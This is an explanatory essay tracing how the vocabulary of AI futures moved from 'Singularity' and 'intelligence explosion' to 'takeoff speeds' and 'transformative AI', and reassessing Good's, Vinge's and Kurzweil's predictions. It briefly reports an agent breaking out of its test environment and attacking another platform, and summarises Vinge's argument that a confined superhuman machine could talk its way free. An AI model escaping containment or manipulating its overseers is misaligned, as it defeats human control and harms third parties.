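# From "Singularity" to "takeoff speeds" and "transformative AI": how the words changed and what that does to old predictions

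## What changed when people stopped saying "Singularity"?

The Singularity is a supposed point in history when technology produces minds more intelligent than human ones. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge set out this sense in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), and added that people's existing models of the future would fail from that point on. The older phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would design a better one still. Up to the 2000s, people who expected machines to overtake humans mostly used these two terms.

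From about 2012, the organisations that study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), and their funders, began to write instead about "takeoff speeds", meaning how fast AI goes from a minor influence on the world to an overwhelming one, and "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as farming or industry did. The new terms refer to different things from the old ones. Good described a mechanism, Vinge described an event, a takeoff speed is a rate, and transformative AI is defined by its effects, so someone can consistently believe in one of the four and doubt the rest.

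Vinge wrote about immortality, "benevolent gods" and the end of the human era, and it is unclear how much of this dropped out of the discussion when people stopped saying "Singularity". It is also unclear whether a forecast from 1965 or 1993 that looks wrong in its original terms would look right in the newer ones, or the reverse.

### AGI, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that "could successfully perform any intellectual task that a human being can". Holden Karnofsky (2016) took this definition from Wikipedia, as it then stood, for *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "superintelligence" for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program that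 beats every grandmaster meets neither definition, because it can do only one thing. Both terms describe a level of ability and imply nothing about how the machine came to exist or how quickly the world changes afterwards.

*When AI builds itself*, by the AI company Anthropic, uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". It adds "We are not there yet", although the company already hands a growing share of its development work to AI. Sam Altman, who heads the AI company OpenAI, stretches the term further. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he described AI tools that help people build better AI as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", while conceding that this differs from a system that rewrites its own code without help. Good's argument relies on the strict sense, since his machines do the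 design work themselves.

### Four kinds of claim

Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity can design a better machine, which can do the same again. Whether this process runs away depends on how much each round of improvement contributes to the next. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) compared it to a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement leads to k others, the total number of improvements, counting the first, is 1 + k + k² + …. The total is 2 when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9. When k is 1 or more, the series has no limit, and growth continues until it meets some physical constraint. A critic can therefore accept that clever machines are possible but dispute the intelligence explosion by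 arguing that k is small.

Vinge's claim concerns an event, the arrival of superhuman intelligence, which he thought could come about in four ways: through computers, large networks together with their users, very close connections between people and machines, or biological improvement of the brain. Any of these would count, because for him "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". He also thought the event would limit foresight, calling it "a point where our models must be discarded". The strong form of this claim is the event-horizon thesis, that humans cannot predict the future after smarter-than-human minds exist. Yudkowsky illustrated the thesis with the chess computer Deep Blue, saying that to know where it will move, you must play at its level.

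When people talk about "takeoff" instead, the subject becomes how fast a transition happens. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, from the research group AI Impacts, describes takeoff as AI going "from being a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one". People who argue about takeoff speed generally assume this will happen and disagree about how abruptly. They also measure abruptness differently. Bostrom uses elapsed time, while the AI researcher Paul Christiano uses whether the world economy completes a slower doubling before a much faster one. Readers therefore need to know which definition of "slow takeoff" a writer is using. Neither measure depends on recursive self-improvement, the mechanism Good proposed. That process might begin gradually, and ordinary human engineering might produce a sudden leap.

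Transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. According to *Transformative AI*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, AGI and superintelligence refer to what a system can do, while transformative AI refers to its effect on humanity. This somewhat oversimplifies the difference, since Karnofsky's longer definition also lets certain capabilities count. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives one motive for the change in terms, which is that "human-level AI" and AGI imply that concern belongs mainly with systems that resemble people or have very general abilities, when a narrower system might also change the world. Karnofsky accordingly set aside debates about machine consciousness and emotion, and counted systems that lack many human abilities.

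"Singularity" is the most ambiguous of the four. Yudkowsky sorted its users into three schools: Vinge's event horizon, Good's intelligence explosion, and accelerating change, which he linked to the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In its strong form, accelerating change is the claim that technology follows smooth exponential curves, so forecasters can predict when future inventions will arrive. Yudkowsky complained that the modest versions of these views support one another while the strong versions conflict. Anyone who extends today's curve of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both the event-horizon thesis, which rules out such forecasts, and the strong intelligence explosion, in which progress would outpace the old curve. He called the mixture of views "Singularity paste". The Alignment Forum's entry on the Singularity still gives the word "a number of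 different meanings", from a period of rapid change to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence.

### One machine and four words

Suppose a company builds an AI system that doubles the pace of drug discovery, so patients get forty years' worth of new medicines in twenty. The system cannot do anything else, such as write software or design chips, and only human engineers improve it.

The drug-making machine is not an example of an intelligence explosion, because its drugs do not help build a better machine. It is not an example of Vinge's Singularity either, because that requires superhuman intellect. Vinge expected that progress without such intellect would bring "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", and faster drug development fits that description well. But if some of the new drugs made people far more intelligent, the machine could indirectly bring about Vinge's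 Singularity by the biological route. A believer in accelerating change would see the machine as one more example of the trend.

The term "takeoff" does not apply yet, because AI has gained influence over one industry, which is far short of overwhelming influence over the world. If AI later gained that much influence, a historian might see the drug machine as an early stage of takeoff, but nobody could measure the speed of takeoff from this one advance.

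Whether the machine counts as transformative AI depends on what the medicines do. Karnofsky expressly included systems that speed up a particular, highly important area of science "even if they are limited in other areas". But the threshold is high, and Open Philanthropy later published a note to stress the "extremely large magnitude" of the change required. Twice as many new medicines would greatly help the sick but would still fall well short of the industrial revolution. If one of them halted ageing, however, work, inheritance, family life and the size of the population would all change for good. The machine would then count as transformative, even if it never improved itself and surpassed people only at finding drugs. A sceptic about the Singularity could therefore accept that this kind of transformative AI is possible.

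### The main uses, 1958 to 2026

- 1958: The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his colleague, recalled a conversation about technical progress approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race".
- 1965: Good published the argument for an "intelligence explosion".
- 1993: Vinge presented his essay at a symposium that a NASA research centre co-sponsored.
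- 2005: Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near*. As Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, summarises it, Kurzweil expected human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of humans and computers around 2045.
- 2013: Yudkowsky took up Good's phrase in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which treats the explosion as a problem about returns on reinvested thinking. In the same year the Singularity Institute, where he worked, became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.
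- 2014: Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, with its slow, moderate and fast takeoffs.
- 2016: Karnofsky defined transformative AI.
- 2018: Christiano published the essay "Takeoff Speeds".
- 2025: Altman put the old word back into a title.
- 2026: Altman said in a July interview, "We are now, like, in the singularity", and Elon Musk wrote much the same on X.

In the earliest entry, Ulam put no quotation marks around the sentence, so the wording is his, and how much von Neumann contributed is uncertain. The sentence was about the acceleration of technology and of changes in human life, not superhuman minds. Yudkowsky credits Vinge with coining the word, which is fair only for its later sense.

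The latest sources mix the meanings again. Altman wrote in his 2025 essay that humanity was past the "event horizon". *Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) explained this as the point at which AI begins to improve itself. That is Good's mechanism, but the image belongs to Vinge's idea of a limit on foresight. In September 2026, the introduction to *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), a sceptical essay on recursive self-improvement, used "fast takeoff" and "technological Singularity" in one sentence as parts of a single expected event. Some researchers are more exact. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* reserves "intelligence explosion" for feedback loops and separates an explosion that software improvements alone could drive from ones that also need better chip technology or faster chip production.

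Much of the dispute over Altman's remark comes from these differences. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Brian Jackson, an industry analyst who denied that the singularity had come. Days earlier, an agent running on OpenAI models had broken out of its test environment and attacked another company's platform, but Jackson objected that it had not set its own goals and could not sustain itself. Neither condition is part of Good's mechanism or Vinge's definition. Altman had described a gradual change in which daily life goes on as normal, so he and Jackson could agree on every fact about the incident and still disagree about the singularity.

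### Old predictions and present words

Historians and sociologists distinguish actors' categories, which are terms the people under study used themselves, in the sense they gave them, from analysts' categories, which a later observer applies to those people whether or not they knew the terms. In *Actor's and Analysts' Categories in the Social Analysis of Science*, the sociologist Harry Collins gives the example of a researcher who uses the idea of a mortgage to study a tribe in the Amazon jungle. The researcher will find nothing consistent, because nobody in the tribe organises life around mortgages. Collins concludes that analysts must build their categories on those of the actors. Yet he also defends overruling the actors at a certain point, as he did when he told physicists that he understood the workings of their controversies better than they did. He worries about analysts who choose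 a side in advance and then overrule the actors or defer to them, depending on which supports that side. People who score old forecasts can do the same by picking the vocabulary that gives the verdict they want.

Presentism is the habit of reading the past through present concepts and concerns. *Making Modern Migraine Medieval* (Foxhall, 2014) gives a medical example in the story of Hildegard of Bingen, a twelfth-century abbess who recorded religious visions and long periods of illness. In 1913 the physician and historian Charles Singer looked at the stars and shimmering lights in a manuscript of her visions and diagnosed migraine. His idea of migraine, which centred on disturbed vision, had existed only since the 1870s. Hildegard's contemporaries knew a disorder called *emigranea*, but they attributed it to black bile and bad humours. She almost certainly never connected it with her own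 pains, which she took for divine punishment. Foxhall does not reject all such diagnoses, but she argues that this one became a "fact" that later writers used for their own purposes.

Some modern names have stronger evidence behind them. Scholars long disputed what caused the Black Death, until researchers found traces of the plague bacterium in skeletons from mass graves across Europe, as *Distinct Clones of Yersinia pestis Caused the Black Death* (2010) reports. The modern name is correct even though the victims had never heard of bacteria. Migraine leaves no such trace in bones, so Singer's diagnosis rests on his own reading of pictures and words.

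Good's own term was "intelligence explosion", and he thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an "ultraintelligent machine" within the twentieth century. In those terms, his forecast failed. Asking whether he foresaw "transformative AI" applies a term that Karnofsky defined half a century later. Vinge had already applied his own term to earlier writers in 1993, when he grouped von Neumann and Good under the Singularity. He acknowledged that their ideas didn't fully match his. He thought von Neumann had meant "normal progress", and that Good had described the runaway growth in intelligence without pursuing "its most disturbing consequences".

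## What did Good and Vinge predict in their own words?

Good first described the explosion in a lecture at an IBM laboratory in December 1958, printed as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Most of the text concerns the cerebral cortex and the perceptron, an early artificial neural network. Near the end, Good imagined a machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, that was good enough to design a better one. An "explosion" would then "clearly occur". He predicted that machines would take over every problem of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. The outcome would be "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled things, so he thought the important task was to give them the aim of serving people.

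Alan Turing, Good's colleague in wartime codebreaking, had already said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and take control. Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early arguments about dangerous AI, quotes this remark but dates the idea of an intelligence explosion to Good's 1959 text.

Good also thought it probable that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it came near a "critical size". If so, the world would go from having no very good machine to having large numbers of excellent ones after "only a very short transition period". He therefore wanted more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because it would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. This prediction is close to what later writers call takeoff speed, but it doesn't depend on the intelligence explosion. The transition would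 be short because small artificial brains are of little use, which could be true even if no machine ever designed another.

Good's second version appeared in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, part of *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology he edited in 1962. He proposed to begin with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the cost, engineers could probably match a human baby, and for a small percentage more, a baby Newton or better. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. The result would be "an explosive development in science", and in a note Good defined "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". Because the 1962 prediction was about science, a historian could check it against the pace of discovery without measuring anyone's intelligence.

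Good also expected the machines to cause overpopulation by eliminating disease, and unemployment through their efficient robots, so they would need to suggest political and economic remedies too. He wanted a single "oracle" under the control of the United Nations. He supposed that if America and Russia each built one, the two would meet at a summit conference and decide to join together. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant this.

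He also acknowledged that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. In that case, machines would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but most of the work would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted humans. Any intelligence explosion would then have to come from specially bred men and women. He thought it "odds on" that there was no such ceiling.

### The argument of 1965

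Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, put the whole argument into one paragraph:

1. An ultraintelligent machine "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
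5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The third step does not quite follow from the first two. By definition the machine designs better than people do, but that doesn't guarantee it can design something better than itself. If people built it, though, it is the best thing human designers have managed, and a far better designer should be able to improve on it, unless it is already at the ceiling Good had discussed in 1962.

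The fourth step is weaker. It moves from "could" to "would", and from one better machine to a long series of them. Good considered one way the series might stop, from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its replacement because it does not want to lose its job. He answered that such a machine could still improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. In this passage he gave no reason to think that each round of improvement would yield as much as the one before, the assumption critics later attacked.

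Good's condition that the machine be docile applies only to the fifth step, the claim that people would not need to invent anything else. A disobedient machine could still set off an explosion, but people might then urgently need another invention. Good also expected the machine to explain how to control it, which implies that its builders would not know beforehand.

Good's explosion argument assumes that an ultraintelligent machine already exists. B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine at double the cost. This prediction about the gap between human-level and superhuman machines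 is separate from the explosion argument and could be wrong even if that argument were sound.

Good opened the paper with a bolder claim: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He supported it only briefly, writing that the machines would create social problems but might solve them, along with those "created by microbes and men". He cited an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes". He added that "the sign is uncertain", because the human race might instead become redundant. He did not reconcile this doubt about whether the machine's value would be positive or negative with his claim that human survival depended on it.

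### What later quotation leaves out

In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*, the filmmaker James Barrat complains that writers almost always drop two parts of the 1965 paper: the opening sentence about survival and the condition that the machine be docile. Vinge kept the docility condition when he quoted Good in 1993, but left out the survival claim. The philosopher John Gray (2023), in *The human era is ending*, quoted the survival claim but put a full stop after "the last invention that man need ever make", leaving out the docility condition and making Good's promise sound unconditional. His version of the opening sentence also has the newer word "super-intelligent" where Good wrote "ultra-intelligent".

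Good's 1959 passage has also been quoted incompletely. The version in one online collection of quotations leaves out the $100 million price and ends just before the paragraph about the short transition, so readers see the choice between Utopia and extermination but not the forecast about speed.

Barrat also reports that Good later reversed the survival claim. Good wrote a short biography of himself, in the third person, when the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award in 1998. In it he wrote that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. He added of himself, "He thinks we are lemmings". Good's former assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave Barrat a copy of the biography years later.

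The report is credible, since the award is on record and Barrat quotes the passage at length, but it rests on a single document known through one writer. Gray's retelling adds no independent evidence. Virginia Tech, where Good had taught, reissued his paper in March 2005 with the survival sentence unchanged, but reprints usually keep the original wording, so this is little evidence of what he believed by then.

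Barrat calls the change a U-turn. Good did reverse his opening sentence, but the danger was not new to him. He had mentioned extermination in 1959, and in 1965 he was uncertain whether the machine's effect would be positive or negative. In the lines Barrat quotes, he also does not withdraw the explosion argument. Gray attributes the change to the risk that self-improving machines would weaken or outwit any rules that made them friendly to humans. That may be a good argument, but Good gave international competition as his reason.

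### From von Neumann's remark to Vinge's Singularity

Vinge cited von Neumann as a forerunner based on one sentence in Ulam's obituary of him. In it, Ulam recalls a conversation about accelerating technology and an approaching singularity "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Ulam gives no date for this. Just before that sentence, he recalls von Neumann's fear that people might come to value abstract science less, and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". By Ulam's account, most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War were "amazingly correct", but the calamity he thought extremely likely soon afterwards never came.

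The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* page quotes a 2001 interview in which Vinge recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He then wrote a short piece for the January 1983 issue of the science magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls the piece "My first in-print fling at the Singularity".

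"We will soon create intelligences greater than our own", Vinge wrote in *Omni*, and history would then reach a point "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time" inside a black hole. As evidence for the second claim, he said that he and his fellow science-fiction writers could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future, and that anyone who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. This shows how far ahead novelists could see, but has little bearing on whether the machines would arrive.

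In 1993 Vinge said that superhumanity was "the essence of the Singularity" to distinguish his view from von Neumann's. Both men thought that affairs would pass beyond what people could follow. Von Neumann, at least in Ulam's account, thought the acceleration of ordinary technology was enough to cause this, but Vinge thought it would take superhuman minds. He explained in the 2001 interview that the future would become unknowable because "the creative impetus would not be from us".

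Later in the 1993 paper, however, Vinge calls "the intellectual runaway" the essence of the Singularity. The two statements disagree if a laboratory builds a mind cleverer than any human, but that mind fails to build a cleverer one. The Singularity has then happened according to the first statement but not the second. Vinge favoured the simpler version when an interviewer for Wired's *Singular Visionary* (1995) asked about it. He called his vision "very narrow" and said that if people ever made machines as smart as humans, it would be a small leap to smarter machines, and that would be the end of the human era.

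### Routes, speed and symptoms

Three of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence involve computers and depend largely on better hardware. He based his forecast mainly on the steady improvement in hardware over the previous decades, so his dates have little support if the breakthrough comes through biology, the fourth route.

Vinge spent much of the paper on "intelligence amplification", which means using computers and networks to make people cleverer, although readers associate the Singularity with AI. He thought amplification was probably a much easier way to get there than pure AI, because human brains already contain solutions to the hardest problems. He suggested teams of humans and computers at chess tournaments, portable access to networks, and direct links between nerves and silicon. He thought the Internet might bring on the Singularity before anything else did. He had hoped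 that amplification would also be safer, but he gave up that hope because it might create "a rather sinister elite", and because a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one descended from animals that had evolved to compete.

Vinge stated his claims about speed with varying confidence. The runaway would "probably occur faster than any technical revolution seen so far". Its trigger would likely be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers involved. He wrote that the change would "perhaps" come "in the blink of an eye". Developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, would likely happen in the next century. He also mentioned a Greg Bear story in which the major changes take hours, but he did not adopt that figure. By 2005 Vinge was using newer terms for the same question. The slides for his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* include the heading "Soft takeoffs versus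 hard takeoffs".

Vinge expected several symptoms before the Singularity. Automation would replace "higher and higher level jobs", leaving truly productive work to an ever smaller elite, and the old predictions of technological unemployment would finally come true. Radical ideas would become commonplace sooner. When he began writing, he said, a new idea took decades to enter the general culture, but now it seemed to take about eighteen months, though he admitted he might just be losing his imagination with age. Artists in other fields would come to share the difficulty that science-fiction writers already felt.

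The prediction about jobs is the more useful test. Better communications would produce the second symptom, the faster spread of ideas, even if no one was close to building a superhuman mind. Replacing people in demanding work requires machines to gain the kind of ability Vinge was forecasting, although cheap, narrow software could account for some of the replacement.

He also described what people would see if the Singularity was not coming. In the early 2000s, hardware performance would begin to level off, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. People would own very powerful machines, but nothing would ever "wake up". This period would probably look like a golden age and would also be "an end of progress", much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969.

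This might happen if the philosophical arguments against thinking machines were right, or if single neurons computed far more than most researchers believed. At a 1992 workshop that Vinge cited, one minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, while another minority's view implied a gap of up to a factor of ten billion. A plateau in hardware would have counted heavily against Vinge's forecast, but continued progress would show only that one obstacle had not appeared.

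Vinge was more certain that nobody could prevent the Singularity if it was possible. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic or military advantage that a law against it merely ensures someone else gets there first. Good gave a similar reason in 1998 for expecting extinction.

Vinge also rejected the docility on which Good's last step depends. He argued that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. To show why confinement would fail, he asked readers to imagine being locked up by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over years of their own time, the prisoners could devise advice that "would incidentally set you free". He also argued that strict built-in rules would make a machine less able than rivals without them, and that competition would favour the more able machines. The confinement argument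 assumes that the machine wants to get out, whereas Good required it to be docile. Vinge gave reasons why competition would work against a docile machine, but he did not show that one was impossible to build.

### The dates

| Text | What was to happen | When | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1959 | A "really useful" artificial brain | Twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" | A guess, on condition that it happens within a century, which is "odds on" |
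| Good, 1962 | Machines that design better machines, and explosive progress in science | 1978 | "For what it is worth, my guess" |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine that is the last invention people need make | Within the twentieth century | "More probable than not" |
| Vinge, 1983 | Intelligences greater than our own | "Soon" | Stated flatly |
| Vinge, 1993, abstract | The technological means to create superhuman intelligence | Within thirty years | Stated flatly |
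| Vinge, 1993, main text | The creation of greater-than-human intelligence | During the next thirty years, and not before 2005 or after 2030 | "I believe" for the thirty years, "I'll be surprised" for the other limits |

Good's first guess, counted from the lecture, runs from 1972 to 1988, with 1978 in the middle, the same year he named in 1962. The guess was conditional, so if "odds on" meant a 60 per cent chance and Good was 80 per cent sure of his range, he gave those years only a 48 per cent chance. The 1965 forecast is firmer, because he thought it more likely than not both that someone would build the machine and that it would be the last necessary invention.

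Vinge's 1993 paper has two deadlines, 2023 and 2030. He added the second because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results in thirty years for the past thirty years, and Vinge wanted to give fixed dates. Superhuman intelligence that arrived in 2027 would meet only the second deadline. In the abstract, Vinge predicted only the means to create superhuman intelligence, which could exist before anyone used them, while in the main text he predicted its creation. Elsewhere he wrote of watching these events from a distance of twenty years, which suggests about 2013, though he may have just wanted a round number.

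Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. He suggested that a dog would gain no human insight from a thousand years of thinking at high speed. He did not say which kind he expected by 2030, so it is also uncertain what would have met the deadlines.

### Gods, immortality and merged selves

The phrase "benevolent gods" comes from Vinge's discussion of control. He had just argued that machines with safe built-in rules would lose out to more dangerous ones. He then imagined the rules working, an outcome he hoped for but thought unlikely. Each person would have a willing slave a thousand times more capable than its owner, and people would live in a universe they never really understood, "filled with benevolent gods". He added that one of his own wishes might be to become one of these gods.

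Vinge asked what people would want if they could shape the Singularity as they liked. He thought they would want humans to become their own successors and to live as long as the universe lasted. But he argued that a mind that never grew would come to resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years, while one that kept growing would eventually have little fellow-feeling with "the soul that it was originally". Even in the best case, then, it is doubtful that the immortal mind would still be the person who wished for immortality.

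Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate far faster than speech allows, so that "pieces of ego can be copied and merged" and a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem it was working on. He called these "essential features of strong superhumanity and the Singularity", so anyone who removes them as mystical decoration loses part of what he meant by "Singularity", at least in its strong form. They also support his claim that the new era would not fit ordinary ideas of good and evil, which he thought depended on separate, unchanging minds with only narrow links between them.

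Vinge hoped that ethics might survive in the form of a "Meta-Golden Rule", which he attributed to Good: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He admitted that he could not find where Good had said it. The paper closes with the physicist Freeman Dyson's line that God is "what mind becomes" after it outgrows "the scale of our comprehension", and Vinge agreed. On that definition, a god is something people might build or become, and the word describes how the result would look to those who stayed behind. This explains why Vinge used religious words for minds he could not expect to understand.

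### A theory of meaning and the end of the human era

Only about four of the nearly sixty pages in Good's 1965 paper are about ultraintelligent machines and their value. Most of the rest is a theory of how brains store meaning, which Good thought engineers would need in order to build the machine. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that a thought corresponds to an assembly of nerve cells firing together. Good added "subassemblies", smaller groups that stay active after the assembly has stopped and make related thoughts more likely. He suggested that the meaning of a statement is its effect on which assemblies fire next. His formula takes the probability that an assembly fires next if the listener has heard that the statement is true, divides it by the probability if the listener has heard that it is false, and takes the logarithm. The meaning of "it is raining" is the set of these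 numbers for all assemblies, and the meaning of "it is not raining" is the same set with the signs reversed.

The theory was meant to show how a brain could save links by storing meanings instead of wordings. If every proposition could be worded in a hundred ways, a brain that stored wordings would need 10,000 links for each pair of associated ideas, while one that stored meanings would need a single link. Good concluded that an affordable ultraintelligent machine would have to work with meanings and be very good at language. He also thought it would probably contain a very large artificial neural network and learn, as a child does, from reward and punishment. These predictions about how the machine would be built can be right even if his predictions about the date and an intelligence explosion are wrong.

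Vinge wrote much less than Good about how a mind works and much more about what would happen to people. Good had hoped for a docile adviser, but Vinge expected the human era to end "shortly after" the technology arrived. He could think of worse outcomes than extinction, such as larger minds keeping human-like minds as components, some with a single-minded dedication that "would put them in a mental hospital in our era".

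Vinge also added the claim that people cannot foresee what follows, and made it central to his argument. Good had come close to saying this, but only in passing. In 1965 he wrote that the explosion would "transform society in an unimaginable way", and he declined to guess on what principles later machines would work. Vinge quoted the forecast immediately before the "unimaginable" remark but stopped there, so his readers did not see how close Good had come to his own view.

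Vinge did not hold to the strong version of the claim. In the 1995 interview he called things "completely unknowable" beyond the Singularity, but two years earlier he had described fast communication, growing minds and merged selves after it, presenting these as analogies and best guesses. That fits a more modest position, that the future after superhuman minds is very hard to predict but some guesses are better than others.

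## Why did AI safety organisations drop the word "Singularity"?

People complained about the word "Singularity" long before any organisation dropped it. In the 1990s many of its users were Extropians, a group of transhumanists (people who want technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death) who discussed the future on an email list. In 1998 Robin Hanson, an economist who took part in those discussions, collected comments on Vinge's idea from philosophers, researchers and science-fiction writers, and Vinge answered some of them.

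Bostrom pointed out that writers used "the singularity" for at least three things: extremely fast technological progress, the creation of superintelligence, and a point beyond which nobody can predict anything. If the first two happened but people could still predict much of what followed, he asked, would the Singularity have failed to happen, or would it have happened and Vinge have been wrong about its nature? He also disliked making unpredictability part of the definition. He argued that if nobody could know anything about the world after the Singularity, nobody would have a reason to try to make it turn out well. This was a serious objection to the event-horizon thesis for people who hoped to make AI safe.

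Another contributor thought the word's mathematical associations encouraged people "with more apocalyptic tendencies" to expect a sudden break. The contributor hoped it was not too late to rename the idea, though the suggested replacements, "the transcendence" and "the transcension", sound more religious than "Singularity".

Hanson mainly disputed Vinge's prediction that smarter minds would produce still smarter ones ever faster. He replied that engineers make the easiest improvements first, so the work gets harder as they become more capable. For decades computers had made engineers far more productive without speeding up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He also asked Vinge to stop describing an "opaque wall" across the future, because he thought the future became gradually harder to foresee the further ahead people looked, as it always had.

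In reply, Vinge reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for a few more years, and that the progress that followed would be harder to understand than any before it. He sorted the possibilities into no Singularity, a "hard takeoff" and a "soft takeoff", so people were already using "takeoff" in 1998 alongside "Singularity", the word it later displaced. Hanson gave up trying to define the concept. As far as he could tell, Vinge meant only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

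### An institute named after the Singularity

Yudkowsky met the internet entrepreneur Brian Atkins on the Extropian list. In July 2000 they founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Sabine Atkins, whom the institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) lists as a founder. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's official purpose until 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals are good for people. The "Singularity" in the name therefore referred to something the founders meant to bring about.

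By 2011 the institute had replaced its stated mission of building such a machine with one of ensuring that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence "benefits society". It kept this mission when it changed its name in 2013, so a change of purpose does not explain the change of name.

From 2006 the institute also ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference it launched with Kurzweil. By 2011 the Summit attracted about 1,000 people and was starting to make a profit. But according to *The Singularity Wars*, a 2013 essay on the groups that used the word, the speakers talked about whatever advanced technology interested them, and few discussed the intelligence explosion. The Summit thus helped spread the broad sense of "Singularity", which the institute's staff later found a nuisance.

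### Kurzweil's curves

Kurzweil (2005) argued in *The Singularity Is Near* that people expect too little change because they assume progress will continue at its present rate, when technology develops exponentially. MIT Libraries' *Year 145* (2011) quotes his definition of the Singularity as a future period of change so rapid and deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". This definition doesn't mention machines or intelligence. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, on the website Less Wrong, found it vaguer than the earlier usage, in which the word referred to the arrival of machine superintelligence.

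Kurzweil was more exact in the questions and answers he wrote for the book's website. People would first merge with their machines, but he called this only "the precursor". Machine intelligence would then redesign itself in ever faster cycles, and the Singularity would come when unenhanced people could no longer follow the progress. This account includes Good's mechanism and something close to Vinge's limit on foresight. But Kurzweil thought people could already draw useful conclusions about what lay beyond it, much as physicists do about black holes without entering them.

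In one of his most famous claims, Ray Kurzweil predicted that the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, because he thought the rate was doubling every decade. The figure follows if each decade is counted at the rate reached by its end, which gives 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

Kurzweil based his dates on computing power. He estimated that matching the whole human brain would take about 10^16 calculations per second, and expected $1,000 to buy that much by 2020. He thought scientists would have effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s, which would supply the software, and that machines would reach human level by the end of that decade. He set the Singularity for 2045, when he expected people to create machine intelligence a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil,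 The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his argument, and in that reconstruction the date appears to come largely from extending hardware trends and guessing how much computation it would take to disrupt society. The date does not depend on an estimate of when machines will begin to design better machines.

Kurzweil's curves are less precise than his dates suggest. On the website, he said that $1,000 would buy a thousand times the power of a human brain by 2030, or 10^19 calculations per second by his main estimate of the brain's power. The book, as AI Impacts reports it, gives 10^17 for the early 2030s. The two figures agree only if the brain needs a hundredth of the computation in his main estimate, as some researchers thought. Otherwise they differ by a factor of a hundred, which is nearly seven years of progress if computing power per dollar doubles about every year, as he expected.

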